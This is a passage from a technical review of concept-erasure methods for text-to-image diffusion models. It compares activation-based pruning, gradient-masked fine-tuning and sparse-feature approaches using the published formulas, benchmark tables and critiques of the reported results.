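Chavhan and colleagues erased each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures per class. On average, a classifier recognised the erased class in 1.7% of pictures and the other nine classes in 85.9%. For UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention weights, the figures were 2.7% and 80.2%. For ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept, they were 12.5% and 66.9%. Parachutes and churches were the hardest classes to erase, and the classifier still recognised them in 7% and 6% of pictures.

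Small differences between methods mean little, because the paper's figures vary between experiments. After erasing the English springer, accuracy on the other classes is 80.1% in the main results but 93.7% in a later comparison of layers. For the French horn, the figures are 88.2% and 74.5%. The two experiments may have used different versions of Stable Diffusion.

Pruning 2% of the weights in the second feed-forward matrices removes only about 0.12% of the U-Net's weights. The removed weights are scattered through the matrices, so the pruned model is no faster than the original.

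For styles, the test used 50 prompts for each of five painters, including Van Gogh and Monet. The CLIP similarity between picture and prompt fell from 42.1 to 26.9, the lowest of the nine methods compared. Overall quality fell somewhat, with FID rising from 14.5 to 16.9 and CLIP similarity dropping from 31.3 to 29.9 on 30,000 ordinary captions from the COCO dataset. Selective Amnesia, which trains the whole image network, erased the styles almost as well (27.1) with hardly any loss of quality (FID of 14.7).

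Chavhan and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, pruning connections that were more important *without* the concept. Their sample pictures kept the Van Gogh style but lost the object. This suggests that the comparison separates style from content, although the evidence is a handful of images.

The reference prompt can also affect what replaces the concept. With "a man" as the target and "a woman" as the reference, the pruned model generated women where the original generated men. Across 35 professions, edits in one direction or the other reversed the person's gender in about 87% of cases. Some of the failures showed no person. These edits were also larger, with $k$ at 5% and masks from 20 steps.

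### Damage to similar concepts

Chavhan and colleagues report that erasing the English springer also removed a few related dog breeds. Imagenette contains only one breed of dog, so the 85.9% can't reflect this damage.

The choice of prompts makes such damage likely. When the pair is "an English springer in a park" and "a park", any connection that helps to draw dogs in general is more active with the first prompt, so it looks specific to springers. In the same way, the shared unit B looked specific to dogs when the base prompt was "truck". A reference prompt such as "a dog in a park" might protect the other breeds but could leave the springer only partly erased.

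Erasing one style can also damage others. After erasing Van Gogh's style, Chavhan and colleagues found that pictures in the styles of four other painters still matched their prompts about as well as they did after an edit with UCE. A later test with a style classifier was less favourable. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and requested pictures in the styles of five other painters. The classifier failed to find the requested style in 39.2% of pictures, compared with 6.2% before the edit. For five unrelated objects, such as cups and bicycles, failures rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

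In the same test, the classifier still detected Van Gogh's style in about a quarter of the pictures generated from prompts for it. So the edit removed the style only partly and also harmed neighbouring styles. Pruning more connections would probably remove more of Van Gogh's style but do more harm to its neighbours.

### Combining the time steps

A diffusion model uses every weight at every denoising step, so the comparison produces a separate mask for each step, and the engineer has to turn these masks into a single edit.

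Chavhan and colleagues chose the first ten steps after trying every number from 1 to 15 on two prompts and looking at the pictures. The concept still appeared when they used too few steps, and the pictures visibly deteriorated when they used more than ten. The early steps are a natural choice because they fix the layout.

Joining masks makes it easy for connections to be included by chance. If each of ten steps flagged a random 1% of connections, the joined mask would contain nearly 10% of them, compared with 1% if every step flagged the same ones. ConceptPrune's masks cover only 1% to 3% of each matrix, so the steps seem to flag mostly the same connections. Still, a connection that passes the test at only one of the ten steps ends up in the joined mask.

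Another drawback is that a weight pruned because the method flags it at step 3 is also missing at step 45, where it may help to draw something unrelated. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, NeurErase, another method from 2026, avoids this by switching neurons off only during the early steps. However, the weights stay in the model, so the program that generates the pictures has to apply the edit each time.

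Deng, Hui and colleagues average over time instead in *Forget-It-All*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. They also use a stricter score. Let $X_j$ be the activations of hidden neuron $j$ and $Y_i$ the values of output channel $i$, both at one time step. The importance of the connection between them is

$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert\;\frac{|\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle|}{\lVert X_j\rVert\,\lVert Y_i\rVert}.$$

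The first two factors make up ConceptPrune's score. The fraction is the absolute cosine between the neuron's contribution to the channel and the channel's final output, so a strong contribution counts for little when those of the other neurons outweigh it. The square of this cosine is the fidelity that Kashyap and colleagues compute for a single contribution in a classifier.

The score for the concept then compares $U$ under the two kinds of prompt:

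$$S_{ij}=\max(0,\;\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b).$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the averages over several samples generated with the concept prompt and the base prompt, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation over the base-prompt samples. A small increase is no longer enough, so a connection with $\mu_c = 3.0$, $\mu_b = 2.75$ and $\sigma_b = 0.4$ scores 0.

Over $T$ steps, Deng and colleagues combine a connection's average score with how often it is among the highest in its layer:

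$$A_{ij}=\tfrac12\cdot\frac1T\sum_t S_{t,ij}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac1T\sum_t \mathbf 1[S_{t,ij}>\tau_t].$$

The threshold $\tau_t$ usually selects the top 5% of connections at each step. Suppose that over ten steps, one connection scores 0.1 every time and is always in the top 5%, while another scores 2.0 once and 0 otherwise. A plain sum would rank the second connection higher, with 2.0 against 1.0. The combined measure ranks the steady connection higher, with 0.55 against 0.15.

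However, the two halves of the formula are in different units. If every score in the example were ten times larger, the results would be 1.0 and 1.05 and the order would reverse. Activation norms grow with the number of image positions, which differs between the stages of a U-Net, so the same formula may rank steady connections higher in one layer and those with brief bursts higher in another.

Finally, a connection must rank in the top $r_2$% of both its row and its whole layer. ConceptPrune ranks only within rows, so it looks for candidates in every output channel, including those that have little to do with the concept.

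### Erasing several classes at once

To erase several classes, Chavhan and colleagues combine the classes' masks. In their test, this left 7% accuracy on the erased classes, with a COCO FID of 17.5. They warn that quality may suffer when the list of classes is very long.

Deng and colleagues found serious damage with only five classes. They erased garbage trucks, cassette players, tench (a fish), English springers and chain saws from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and measured accuracy on the other five Imagenette classes:

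| Class to be kept | Joined ConceptPrune masks | Forget-It-All masks |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 48.3% | 77.2% |
| Golf ball | 62.7% | 81.7% |
| Church | 51.0% | 68.9% |
| French horn | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| Gas pump | 22.5% | 67.9% |
| Reported average | 52.4% | 76.7% |

The class figures actually average 53.7% and 76.4%. Both methods erased the five targets, leaving 2.7% and 2.1% accuracy on them. The joined ConceptPrune masks also removed most gas pumps, which were not a target for either method. *Concept Acupuncturist* explains this kind of damage by proposing that a single neuron may carry several concepts.

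Forget-It-All does considerable damage too. In a separate test, the unedited model drew these five classes recognisably 94% of the time, so the edit may have lowered that rate by about 18 percentage points.

### Sparing connections that many classes flag

Deng and colleagues noticed that a small group of connections responds to most of the target concepts. They reason that these connections must serve a general purpose, so they keep them. Given $C$ target concepts, they keep any connection that appears in at least $\lceil\alpha C\rceil$ of the $C$ masks, with $\alpha$ set to 0.6 for objects and 0.8 for styles.

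With ten objects, the threshold is six. A connection that appears in one to five masks, such as one found only in the "golf ball" mask, is removed, while a connection in six or more is kept.

With a single concept, the rule as written prunes nothing. The threshold is $\lceil 0.6\rceil=1$, and every connection in the only mask reaches it, so all of them stay. Yet Deng and colleagues report the time and memory needed to erase one concept, and recommend using "naked" alone to remove explicit pictures. Presumably they apply the single mask directly in these cases, but the formula has no such exception, so anyone who implements the method from the formula has to add one.

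They also varied $\alpha$ while erasing all ten Imagenette classes. The CLIP scores are for ordinary COCO captions, where the unedited model scores 31.42:

| Setting | Flagged connections spared | Accuracy on erased classes | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.06% | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.65% | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| $\alpha=0.4$ | 2.9% | 5.2% | 29.78 |

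Sparing fewer than one in a thousand flagged connections recovers about a quarter of the lost CLIP score, so a few connections seem to matter a great deal for ordinary pictures. Sparing more brings only small further gains, and the erased classes start to return.

The joined ConceptPrune masks scored 27.93 in the same ten-class test and left 7.3% accuracy on the erased classes. Even without the rule, the new masks erase classes better and do slightly less damage. The comparison is less certain, though, because 33% of golf balls survived the joined mask, compared with 0% in ConceptPrune's single-class test. The joined mask contains ConceptPrune's own mask for golf balls, so it should erase them at least as well. The two groups may have used different prompts or settings.

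The size of the masks may explain much of the gap in the five-class test. Deng and colleagues set $r_2$ to 0.7% for each of the five targets, so together their masks can cover at most 3.5% of each matrix. ConceptPrune flags up to 2% per class at each of ten steps, so its five masks could easily cover 10%. A comparison with equal numbers of pruned weights would show whether Forget-It-All chooses better weights to prune or mainly prunes fewer.

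Another weakness of the rule is that it counts only the concepts on the list to be erased. A connection that draws both garbage trucks and ambulances looks specific to garbage trucks if ambulances aren't on the list. The opposite error is possible when the targets resemble each other. If the list were ten dog breeds, all ten masks might contain the connections that draw dogs in general, and the rule would keep those connections. That would help preserve breeds that aren't on the list, but it could make the ten targets harder to erase. This may already happen with styles, which need the higher threshold of 0.8 before forgetting works well, perhaps because all painters' masks share connections for brushwork and canvas.

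Forget-It-All has a much smaller advantage over joined ConceptPrune masks when removing five painters' styles than when removing objects. CLIP similarity to the style prompts fell to 27.5 with Forget-It-All and 27.9 with ConceptPrune, and COCO FID was 16.7 and 18.4, respectively.

### How many concepts the method can remove

Computing a mask takes about 11 seconds per concept by one of the paper's measurements and 1.4 minutes by another, so computing time is not the obstacle to handling long lists of concepts.

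Deng and colleagues added 40 common ImageNet classes to the ten from Imagenette and erased increasing numbers of them. They judged the pictures acceptable with up to about 45 classes erased. They write that erasing hundreds of concepts requires pruning more connections, and the pictures get worse. They suggest adding fine-tuning to repair the damage.

In the same experiment, average forgetting improved for both Forget-It-All and ConceptPrune as the list of target classes grew. One would also expect this if each class's mask damages the other classes, because such damage counts as success when every class in the test is a target.

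### Which matrix to prune

Both groups found the second feed-forward matrix a better place to prune than the other parts of the U-Net they tested. The table shows Deng and colleagues' results. The last column is the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in pictures generated from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

| Matrix pruned | Accuracy on ten erased classes | CLIP score | Nudity detections |
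|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 31.4 | 743 |
| Feed-forward, second | 1.9% | 29.5 | 32 |
| Feed-forward, first | 7.0% | 27.8 | 56 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9% | 29.7 | 126 |
| Cross-attention values | 73.4% | 30.8 | 240 |
| Self-attention keys | 78.4% | 30.7 | 205 |
| Self-attention values | 80.8% | 30.9 | 190 |

Self-attention works like cross-attention, except that the keys and values also come from the image. Results for cross-attention keys varied widely around the average for different classes. Pruning these keys removed almost all garbage trucks (0.7% left) but almost no French horns (97.8% left).

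The contrast may come partly from the sizes of the matrices. The cross-attention keys hold about 10 million weights, a fifth as many as the second feed-forward matrices, so pruning the same percentage removes far fewer weights. But size can't explain why the first feed-forward matrices do worse, since they are larger than the second.

Chavhan and colleagues give a more direct reason for pruning the second feed-forward matrix. They compared the activations entering each kind of layer with and without the concept, and the distributions clearly differed only at that matrix. Pruning the text encoder instead removed English springers almost completely (1% left) but reduced accuracy on the other classes to 42.3%. It also lowered the number of nude pictures by only 9.1%, compared with 94.1% when they pruned the second feed-forward matrix.

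Pruning weights in the feed-forward layers is useful for removing a model's ability to draw a class, not only its response to the class's name, because these layers process the image itself. Later fine-tuning can still bring a pruned concept back.

### Finding the place and then fine-tuning it

Some recent methods locate the relevant weights but fine-tune them instead of deleting them. *Sculpting Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask to decide which weights may change during fine-tuning. It adds up the gradients during a warm-up phase, then unlocks the half of the cross-attention weights with the largest totals. Every 100 training steps, it locks some of these weights again and unlocks an equal number of others whose gradients have grown. It swaps fewer weights towards the end of training.

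The training replaces each class with a broader category. For example, it moves the model's prediction for "tench" towards its prediction for "fish", and trains the model to keep drawing fish properly. When the engineer erases classes one after another, another loss term keeps the new model close to the previous version so that erased classes do not return.

Changing the mask during training left 8.4% accuracy after removing all ten Imagenette classes, compared with 17.5% for a fixed mask. For three classes, the results were 9.3% and 19.4%. Removal was less effective when the mask changed too often or too rarely, with about 12% accuracy left at intervals of 50 or 400 steps. The weights that matter for a class evidently change during training. Pruning has a milder version of this problem, because ConceptPrune scores every layer in the intact model, but pruning the early layers changes the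 inputs to later ones.

Fine-tuning seems to protect the other classes better than pruning does, but to erase the target classes less thoroughly. After erasing six classes, Li, Xiao and colleagues measured 14.0% accuracy on those six and 91% on the remaining four. The harmonic mean of forgetting and preserving is 0.88, against 0.86 for Forget-It-All with five classes. The two tests used different classes and model versions, so they don't establish which method is better overall. Unlocking weights throughout the U-Net for fine-tuning removed the ten classes almost completely, but lowered the CLIP score from about 26 to 20.

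Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit directly. Their method, CeFlune, treats each whole weight matrix as one component. It records how the matrix's response changes over the 50 steps, once with the concept as the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and selects the matrices where the two curves are not significantly correlated. For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it selected six matrices with 11 million weights. Across six concepts, these were the results of different edits:

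| Edit | Pictures without the erased concept | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 25.8 |
| Set the selected matrices to zero | 87.5% | 21.5 |
| Fine-tune the selected matrices | 96.8% | 24.6 |
| Fine-tune the same number of random matrices | 67.1% | 25.1 |

The selected matrices give much better forgetting than random ones, but zeroing them is worse than fine-tuning them on both measures. An entire matrix has too many functions to delete. Li, Liu and colleagues found that the sets of matrices for some pairs of concepts from different categories overlap by as much as 71%. This is a reason to fine-tune large components instead of deleting them, but it is weaker evidence against methods that delete a few scattered connections.

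The selection also depends on how many pictures the engineer generates. The set of matrices selected for parachutes with one random seed overlapped by only 20% on average with the set from 60 seeds. With 50 seeds, the overlap was 83%. Deng and colleagues report that their connection masks are much less sensitive to the number of samples. Accuracy on erased classes was 2.7% with one sample per concept and 1.9% with ten. But they measured the result of the edit rather than the overlap between masks, and different masks can produce the same result.

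A third option is to change activations instead of weights. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares activations for pairs of prompts, much as ConceptPrune does, but then replaces the concept's activations during image generation. This edit is easy to undo, which suits a company that runs the model on its own servers but not one that publishes the weights, because users could skip the replacement step.

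### Larger U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Pruning by activations also works on SDXL, which has a larger U-Net and two text encoders. Deng and colleagues erased the ten Imagenette classes from it, reducing accuracy from 91.5% to 3.2%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.8 to 30.5, and FID rose from 13.4 to 17.8. UCE left accuracy at 12.6% and worsened both CLIP score and FID more. Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for painters' styles. It erased all five styles better than UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and four of the five on SDXL, but Chavhan and colleagues report no measure of what else the edits changed.

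In the only published test on a diffusion transformer, Li, Liu and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3 and erased six concepts, one at a time. The concept was absent from 97.8% of pictures, up from 31.4% before the edit. But the CLIP score on unrelated captions fell from 25.4 to 15.2, so the pictures largely stopped matching their prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same group's version of ConceptPrune had lowered the score only from 25.8 to 25.6.

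The concepts can be removed from this model. When the group applied SalUn, Fan and colleagues' fine-tuning method, to Stable Diffusion 3, the concept was absent from 92.8% of pictures and the CLIP score didn't fall. The problem may lie in the adaptation, since settings that suit a U-Net could remove far too much from a transformer, or the transformer's feed-forward layers may share more connections between concepts. Measuring the damage at different shares of pruned weights would help to separate these explanations.

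Both methods are also harder to apply to models that need only a few steps. ConceptPrune uses the first ten of 50 steps to find the connections that form an object, before the model fills in detail. SDXL-Turbo takes at most four steps, so it has to form the object and fill in detail in the same step. Four steps are also too few for Forget-It-All's average over time to distinguish a steady response from a brief one.

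## Choosing weights by gradients on the data to be forgotten

ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All choose weights by comparing activations. The other common approach uses gradients, which measure how fast a loss changes as each weight changes. It computes the gradient of a loss on the forget set and trains only the weights where the gradient is largest.

Fan and colleagues introduced this rule in SalUn, posted in 2023 and published at ICLR in 2024. They applied it to both classifiers and diffusion models, so the paper shows how the rule has to change from one to the other.

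### SalUn's mask

Let $\theta_o$ be the original weights and $\ell_f$ the loss on the forget set. The mask is

$$m=\mathbf 1\big(\,|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta_o)|\ge\gamma\,\big),$$

and the edited weights are $\theta_o+m\odot\Delta\theta$, where training chooses $\Delta\theta$. Weights with a zero in the mask keep their original values. For four weights with gradients 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.02 and a threshold of 0.3, only the first two may change.

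Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median, so half of the network's weights can change. They describe it as the median of the gradient itself, but many gradients are negative, so that median is probably close to zero and nearly every weight would pass the threshold. Selecting half of the weights requires the median of the absolute values.

SalUn averages the gradient over the forget set before taking the absolute value, so gradients with opposite signs cancel out. A weight with a gradient of 1 on half of the pictures and −1 on the rest scores 0, while a mean squared gradient would give it 1. SalUn also computes the mask without the retain set, so it relies on the training that follows to protect the other classes.

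### From classifiers to diffusion models

For a classifier, $\ell_f$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. For a diffusion model, Fan and colleagues instead use the squared error in predicting the noise.

They also had to change the relabelling. In a classifier, each picture $x$ in the forget set gets a random wrong label $y'$, and the marked weights learn to minimise

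$$\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta;x,y')+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta;x,y).$$

A picture of an airplane might get the label "truck". In a diffusion model the label is an input, so there is no output label to replace. SalUn instead trains the model to make the same prediction for the forgotten class $c$ as for another class $c'$:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{forget},\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\rVert^2+\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{MSE}}(\text{retain}).$$

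When a user then asks for an airplane, the model removes noise as if the user had asked for a truck. Both predictions in the first term come from the model being trained, so the model could also reduce the loss by drawing airplanes when asked for trucks. The second term, the ordinary training loss on the retain set, discourages this.

The last change is that the engineer must sample noise levels. A classifier has one loss per picture, but a diffusion model's loss also varies with the time step $t$ and the noise $\epsilon$, so the engineer can only estimate the average gradient from random draws. With too few draws, the mask depends on which time steps were drawn and may miss weights that matter mainly at other steps.

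### What SalUn achieved

Fan and colleagues erased one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 in about two and a half minutes, while retraining took 42 minutes. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to 0.1%, compared with 10.7% after random labelling without a mask.

In Stable Diffusion, they erased each Imagenette class in turn. A classifier recognised the erased class in 0.2% of pictures on average, and FID on the other classes was 1.22. With ESD, the figures were 0.6% and 1.49. They don't report accuracy for the nine remaining classes, so one of them could be damaged without these results showing it.

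Results depend heavily on the share of weights allowed to change. When Fan and colleagues let only 10% of the weights change in a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the model still generated airplanes. With 90%, it stopped generating them, but picture quality fell. In classifiers, the best share depended on the size of the forget set. Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the mask with a penalty on the total size of the changes, but this soft version did no better than the hard threshold. *WSS-CL* (2025), a later method for classifiers, uses a sigmoid function to give each weight a soft saliency value.

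### Recomputing the mask during training

SalUn computes its mask once, on the original model. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) found that the set of marked weights changes after every training step, so its method, TRuST, recomputes the mask after each step. TRuST selects weights only from the query, key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

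TRuST also uses a different gradient, that of the CLIP score between the concept's prompt and a picture generated from that prompt. A weight passes if the size of its gradient exceeds $\mu+\xi\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient sizes and $\xi$ is usually 2.

Mansi and colleagues call the selected weights "concept neurons" and define each as a single parameter. But they report only 15 at $\xi=2$, which is hard to reconcile with matrices that hold millions of weights. They also show gradients averaged over attention heads, so the counts may refer to heads.

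They offer two training losses. The first, CIP, penalises the number of selected weights. Most small changes to the weights leave this number unchanged, so the formula as written gives almost no gradient, and an implementer would need a smooth substitute. The second, CSR, penalises the logarithm of the gradient of the predicted noise with respect to the weights, to make the output less sensitive to them. Both add the ordinary training loss on pictures of other concepts. Without that term, erasing "dog" with CIP also damaged generated images of cats.

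The table shows the cost of erasing a concept on one A100 GPU. SalUn++ is a version of SalUn that Mansi and colleagues built by recomputing its mask at every step:

| Method | Training steps | Pictures | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1,300 | 800 | 2 |
| SalUn++ | 900 | 800 | 6 |
| TRuST with CIP | 100 | 350 | 0.72 |
| TRuST with CSR | 60 | 350 | 0.25 |

Recomputing the mask saved SalUn 400 steps but tripled the time. It also somewhat reduced damage to other concepts. TRuST's much larger saving must come from the CLIP gradient, the new losses or both, but this comparison doesn't show which.

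When Mansi and colleagues erased nudity, SalUn raised FID by 27.3 and TRuST with CIP raised it by 0.02. SalUn's large rise may partly reflect a narrow retain set. In Fan and colleagues' own nudity experiment, the retain set was 800 generated pictures of clothed people, which would do little to preserve the model's ability to generate landscapes or animals.

TRuST also resisted attacks better than SalUn. An attack with full access to the edited weights, which searched for prompts that bring nudity back, succeeded 1.2% of the time against TRuST and 32% against SalUn. However, in a later test of numerical precision, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time against TRuST with CIP at full precision, so the 1.2% figure may be too low.

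Mansi and colleagues also tried switching off the selected components without training. For Van Gogh, switching off 23 components removed the style but damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. For "dog", they switched off all 14 selected components and the model still drew dogs. They conclude that the information is spread across the network. Redundant components, like units C and C′ in the earlier example, could also explain the dog result.

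### Distillation without training pictures

*PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds SalUn's mask to an existing method, Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD). SFD trains a new one-step generator to imitate a diffusion model on every class except the forgotten one. For that class, the generator imitates a "cover" class instead, so a request for an airplane might produce a car.

SFD trains a new generator using two other networks. The original diffusion model stays fixed and estimates the clean picture behind a noisy one. An auxiliary network learns to make the same kind of estimate for the generator's pictures. The difference between the two estimates indicates how the generator's pictures should change. The generator supplies all the pictures, so SFD needs none of the original training data.

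PECKER computes the mask from the noise-prediction loss on the forget set. Batches of the forgotten class update only the weights the mask selects, and batches of other classes update every weight. To avoid using real data, an engineer would have to compute the mask on generated images too, although the formula does not specify this.

The results for erasing airplanes from models trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a ten-class set with larger pictures, were:

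| Data | Method | Airplanes still recognised | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SFD | 6.3% | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | PECKER | 1.2% | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Selective Amnesia | 0.0% | 13.80 |
| STL-10 | SFD | 0.9% | 20.84 |
| STL-10 | PECKER | 0.5% | 19.49 |
| STL-10 | Selective Amnesia | 0.0% | 14.42 |

On CIFAR-10, the mask improved forgetting with almost no loss of quality. On STL-10, it made little difference to forgetting, and Selective Amnesia, which uses real images, had a clearly better FID. Ma and colleagues also list FIDs of 303 and 274 for retrained models, but these figures aren't useful as a reference because a working generator would score far lower on the classes it was trained to generate.

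Their test on celebrities shows how a good forgetting score can mislead. After they replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle-aged man", a detector recognised him in only 0.4% of pictures with faces. But 18.9% of the pictures had no face, up from 10.4% before the edit, so part of the forgetting came from failing to draw a face. With SFD, 1.8% of pictures had no face.

### Selecting directions with SEMU

A gradient mask selects individual entries of a weight matrix, but in *SEMU*, Sendera, Struski and colleagues (2025) select directions instead. They call SalUn's choice of 50% arbitrary and propose a rule that sets the size of the edit separately for each layer.

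For a layer with weight matrix $A$, they compute the forgetting gradient $G$ and its singular value decomposition, $G=U\Sigma V^\top$. This writes $G$ as a sum of simple patterns, with the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ giving their strengths. They keep the smallest number $r$ of patterns that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le r}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\ge\gamma .$$

If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first pattern accounts for 73% of the sum of their squares and the first two for 91%. With $\gamma=0.9$, the method keeps those two.

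The edited layer is $A+U_rRV_r^\top$, where only the $r\times r$ matrix $R$ is trainable and starts at zero. If $A$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and $r=20$, $R has 400 trainable numbers, compared with a million in $A$. The product $U_rRV_r^\top$ can still change every entry of $A$, so the edit is not sparse, although Sendera and colleagues describe it as changing a small fraction of the weights.

SEMU needs no retain set during training, because the small number of directions limits the damage. To protect the other classes further, Sendera and colleagues first remove the part of $G$ that points along $A$ itself:

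$$G_\perp=G-\frac{\langle G,A\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert^2}A .$$

This prevents very little because it rules out only one of the example's million directions, the one that rescales the whole matrix.

Sendera and colleagues report results competitive with methods that use far more data and change more parameters. In their classifier experiments, they tried values of $\gamma$ between 60% and 95% and reported the best model. Choosing the best model requires images of the other classes, so this step needs some retained data. The directions come from the original model, so they may go out of date during training, as SalUn's mask does.

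### Activations or gradients

The two approaches make different demands on someone editing a diffusion model:

| | Activation scoring with pruning | Gradient mask with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for scoring | Forward passes only | Forward and backward passes |
| Time per concept in Stable Diffusion 1.x | 11 seconds to 1.4 minutes for a Forget-It-All mask | 15 minutes to 2 hours for TRuST and SalUn, including training |
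| Data | Pairs of prompts | Pictures of the concept, and usually of other concepts |
| Selected weights | Set to zero | Trained to new values |
| Main settings | Share of weights, time steps, base prompt | Share of weights, learning rate, length of training, balance of the two losses, replacement concept |

Memory may determine the choice of method for large models. Activation scoring needs memory for the weights and a running total for each hidden neuron or connection. Fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, needs memory for the weights plus a gradient and two running averages for each weight. At 32-bit precision, this takes about 14 GB for Stable Diffusion's U-Net and 90 GB for a model of 5.6 billion parameters, before counting activations. A scattered mask does not reduce this unless the software stores gradients and averages only for the marked weights. SEMU reduces it because the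 optimiser handles only the small matrices $R$.

Someone who cannot obtain the training data can use the model to generate the necessary pictures, provided that it produces the concept well enough. Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion itself to generate both picture sets for their nudity experiment.

Fine-tuning can repair damage as it goes, but it has more settings that can be chosen badly. Fan and colleagues set the weight on the retain loss to 0.001 for their small CIFAR-10 model and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion. For TRuST, lowering $\xi$ from 2 to 1 reduced the average of forgetting and preserving accuracy from 100% to 93.4%. Raising it to 3 kept the average at 100% but took almost three times as many steps.

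### Replacing the mask with a random one

A gradient mask is useful only if it does better than a random mask of the same size. Comparing it with unmasked training isn't enough, because training fewer weights may limit the damage regardless of which weights are chosen. This limitation applies to the comparison between PECKER and SFD, and to much of the evidence for SalUn.

Fan and colleagues tried a random mask on their CIFAR-10 diffusion model. Some requests for airplanes then produced noise, and several other classes looked worse, whereas SalUn's mask left the other classes intact. They published sample pictures of this comparison for one erased class, but no measurements.

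Habbati and colleagues ran a much more careful test in July 2026, but only on classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks to forget one class with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of equal size, and with no mask, keeping the loss, learning rate and number of epochs the same. They then measured how recoverable the forgotten class still was from the network's internal activations. The three versions were statistically equivalent on this measure. On CIFAR-10, all of them left the class about 52 percentage points more recoverable than in a network retrained without that class.

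A mask based on squared gradients selected nearly the same weights as SalUn's mask and gave the same result. Habbati and colleagues also froze the last block and the output layer, where most of the gradient is, and trained only the earlier layers. Even then, the network stopped giving the forgotten label, but a linear classifier could still identify the class from its activations.

These findings may be compatible with Fan and colleagues' pictures. Habbati and colleagues measured what remained of the forgotten class inside a classifier, while the pictures show damage to a generator's output. A mask could affect that damage without affecting what remains of the class.

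The benefit of masking weights may also depend on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves, so freezing it changes little. Adam rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients can move about as far as the others. Freezing those weights would then prevent many unnecessary changes. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Masks that cover half of the network are also poorly suited to comparing SalUn's selection with a random one. A random half contains, on average, half of the weights that SalUn selected, spread over the same layers, so both masks leave plenty of weights to change to forget the class. If each mask covered 1% of the weights, the two would share only about 1% of their selection, and a bad choice of weights should be easier to detect.

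The closest such test in a diffusion model is Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning CeFlune's selected matrices with fine-tuning random ones, although CeFlune selects by responses instead of gradients. Selecting the matrices clearly helped, but fine-tuning random ones still achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the forgetting came from the training itself.

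## Sparse features and layer-level location where neurons mix concepts

Methods that use activation scores or gradient masks select from the network's own neurons and weights. If the same neuron helps to draw horses, churches and guitars (a *polysemantic* neuron), no choice of neurons will remove horses completely and leave the other two intact. Since 2025, several groups have tried to avoid this problem by looking for a concept in combinations of neurons.

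### Two concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations $(0.8, 0.6)$ for a horse and $(0.6, -0.8)$ for a church. Later layers detect a horse by taking the dot product of the activations with $u=(0.8,0.6)$, and a church by taking it with $v=(0.6,-0.8)$. These directions are perpendicular, so neither concept registers as the other, but each direction depends on both neurons.

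| Edit | Horse signal in a picture of a horse | Church signal in a picture of a church |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Delete neuron 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Delete neuron 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the part along $u$ | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either neuron weakens both concepts without removing either. Only subtracting a direction removes one concept and leaves the other intact, as in the earlier example with dogs, wolves and trucks.

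Even that fails when a layer has more concepts than neurons. If we add guitars and the three directions $u$, $v$ and $w$ point 120 degrees apart, any two have a dot product of $-0.5$. Subtracting the part along the horse direction $u$ then lowers the church signal from 1 to 0.75. Applying the edit only when the horse signal is positive avoids this. The horse signal for a church is $-0.5$, so the edit leaves the church signal unchanged.

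This works best when few concepts are present at once. If a picture contains both a horse and a church, the activations are $u+v$ and each signal is only 0.5, because the two partly cancel.

### How SAeUron finds and suppresses features

A *sparse autoencoder* learns such directions from data. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

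The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a term that reactivates features that have been inactive for a long time.

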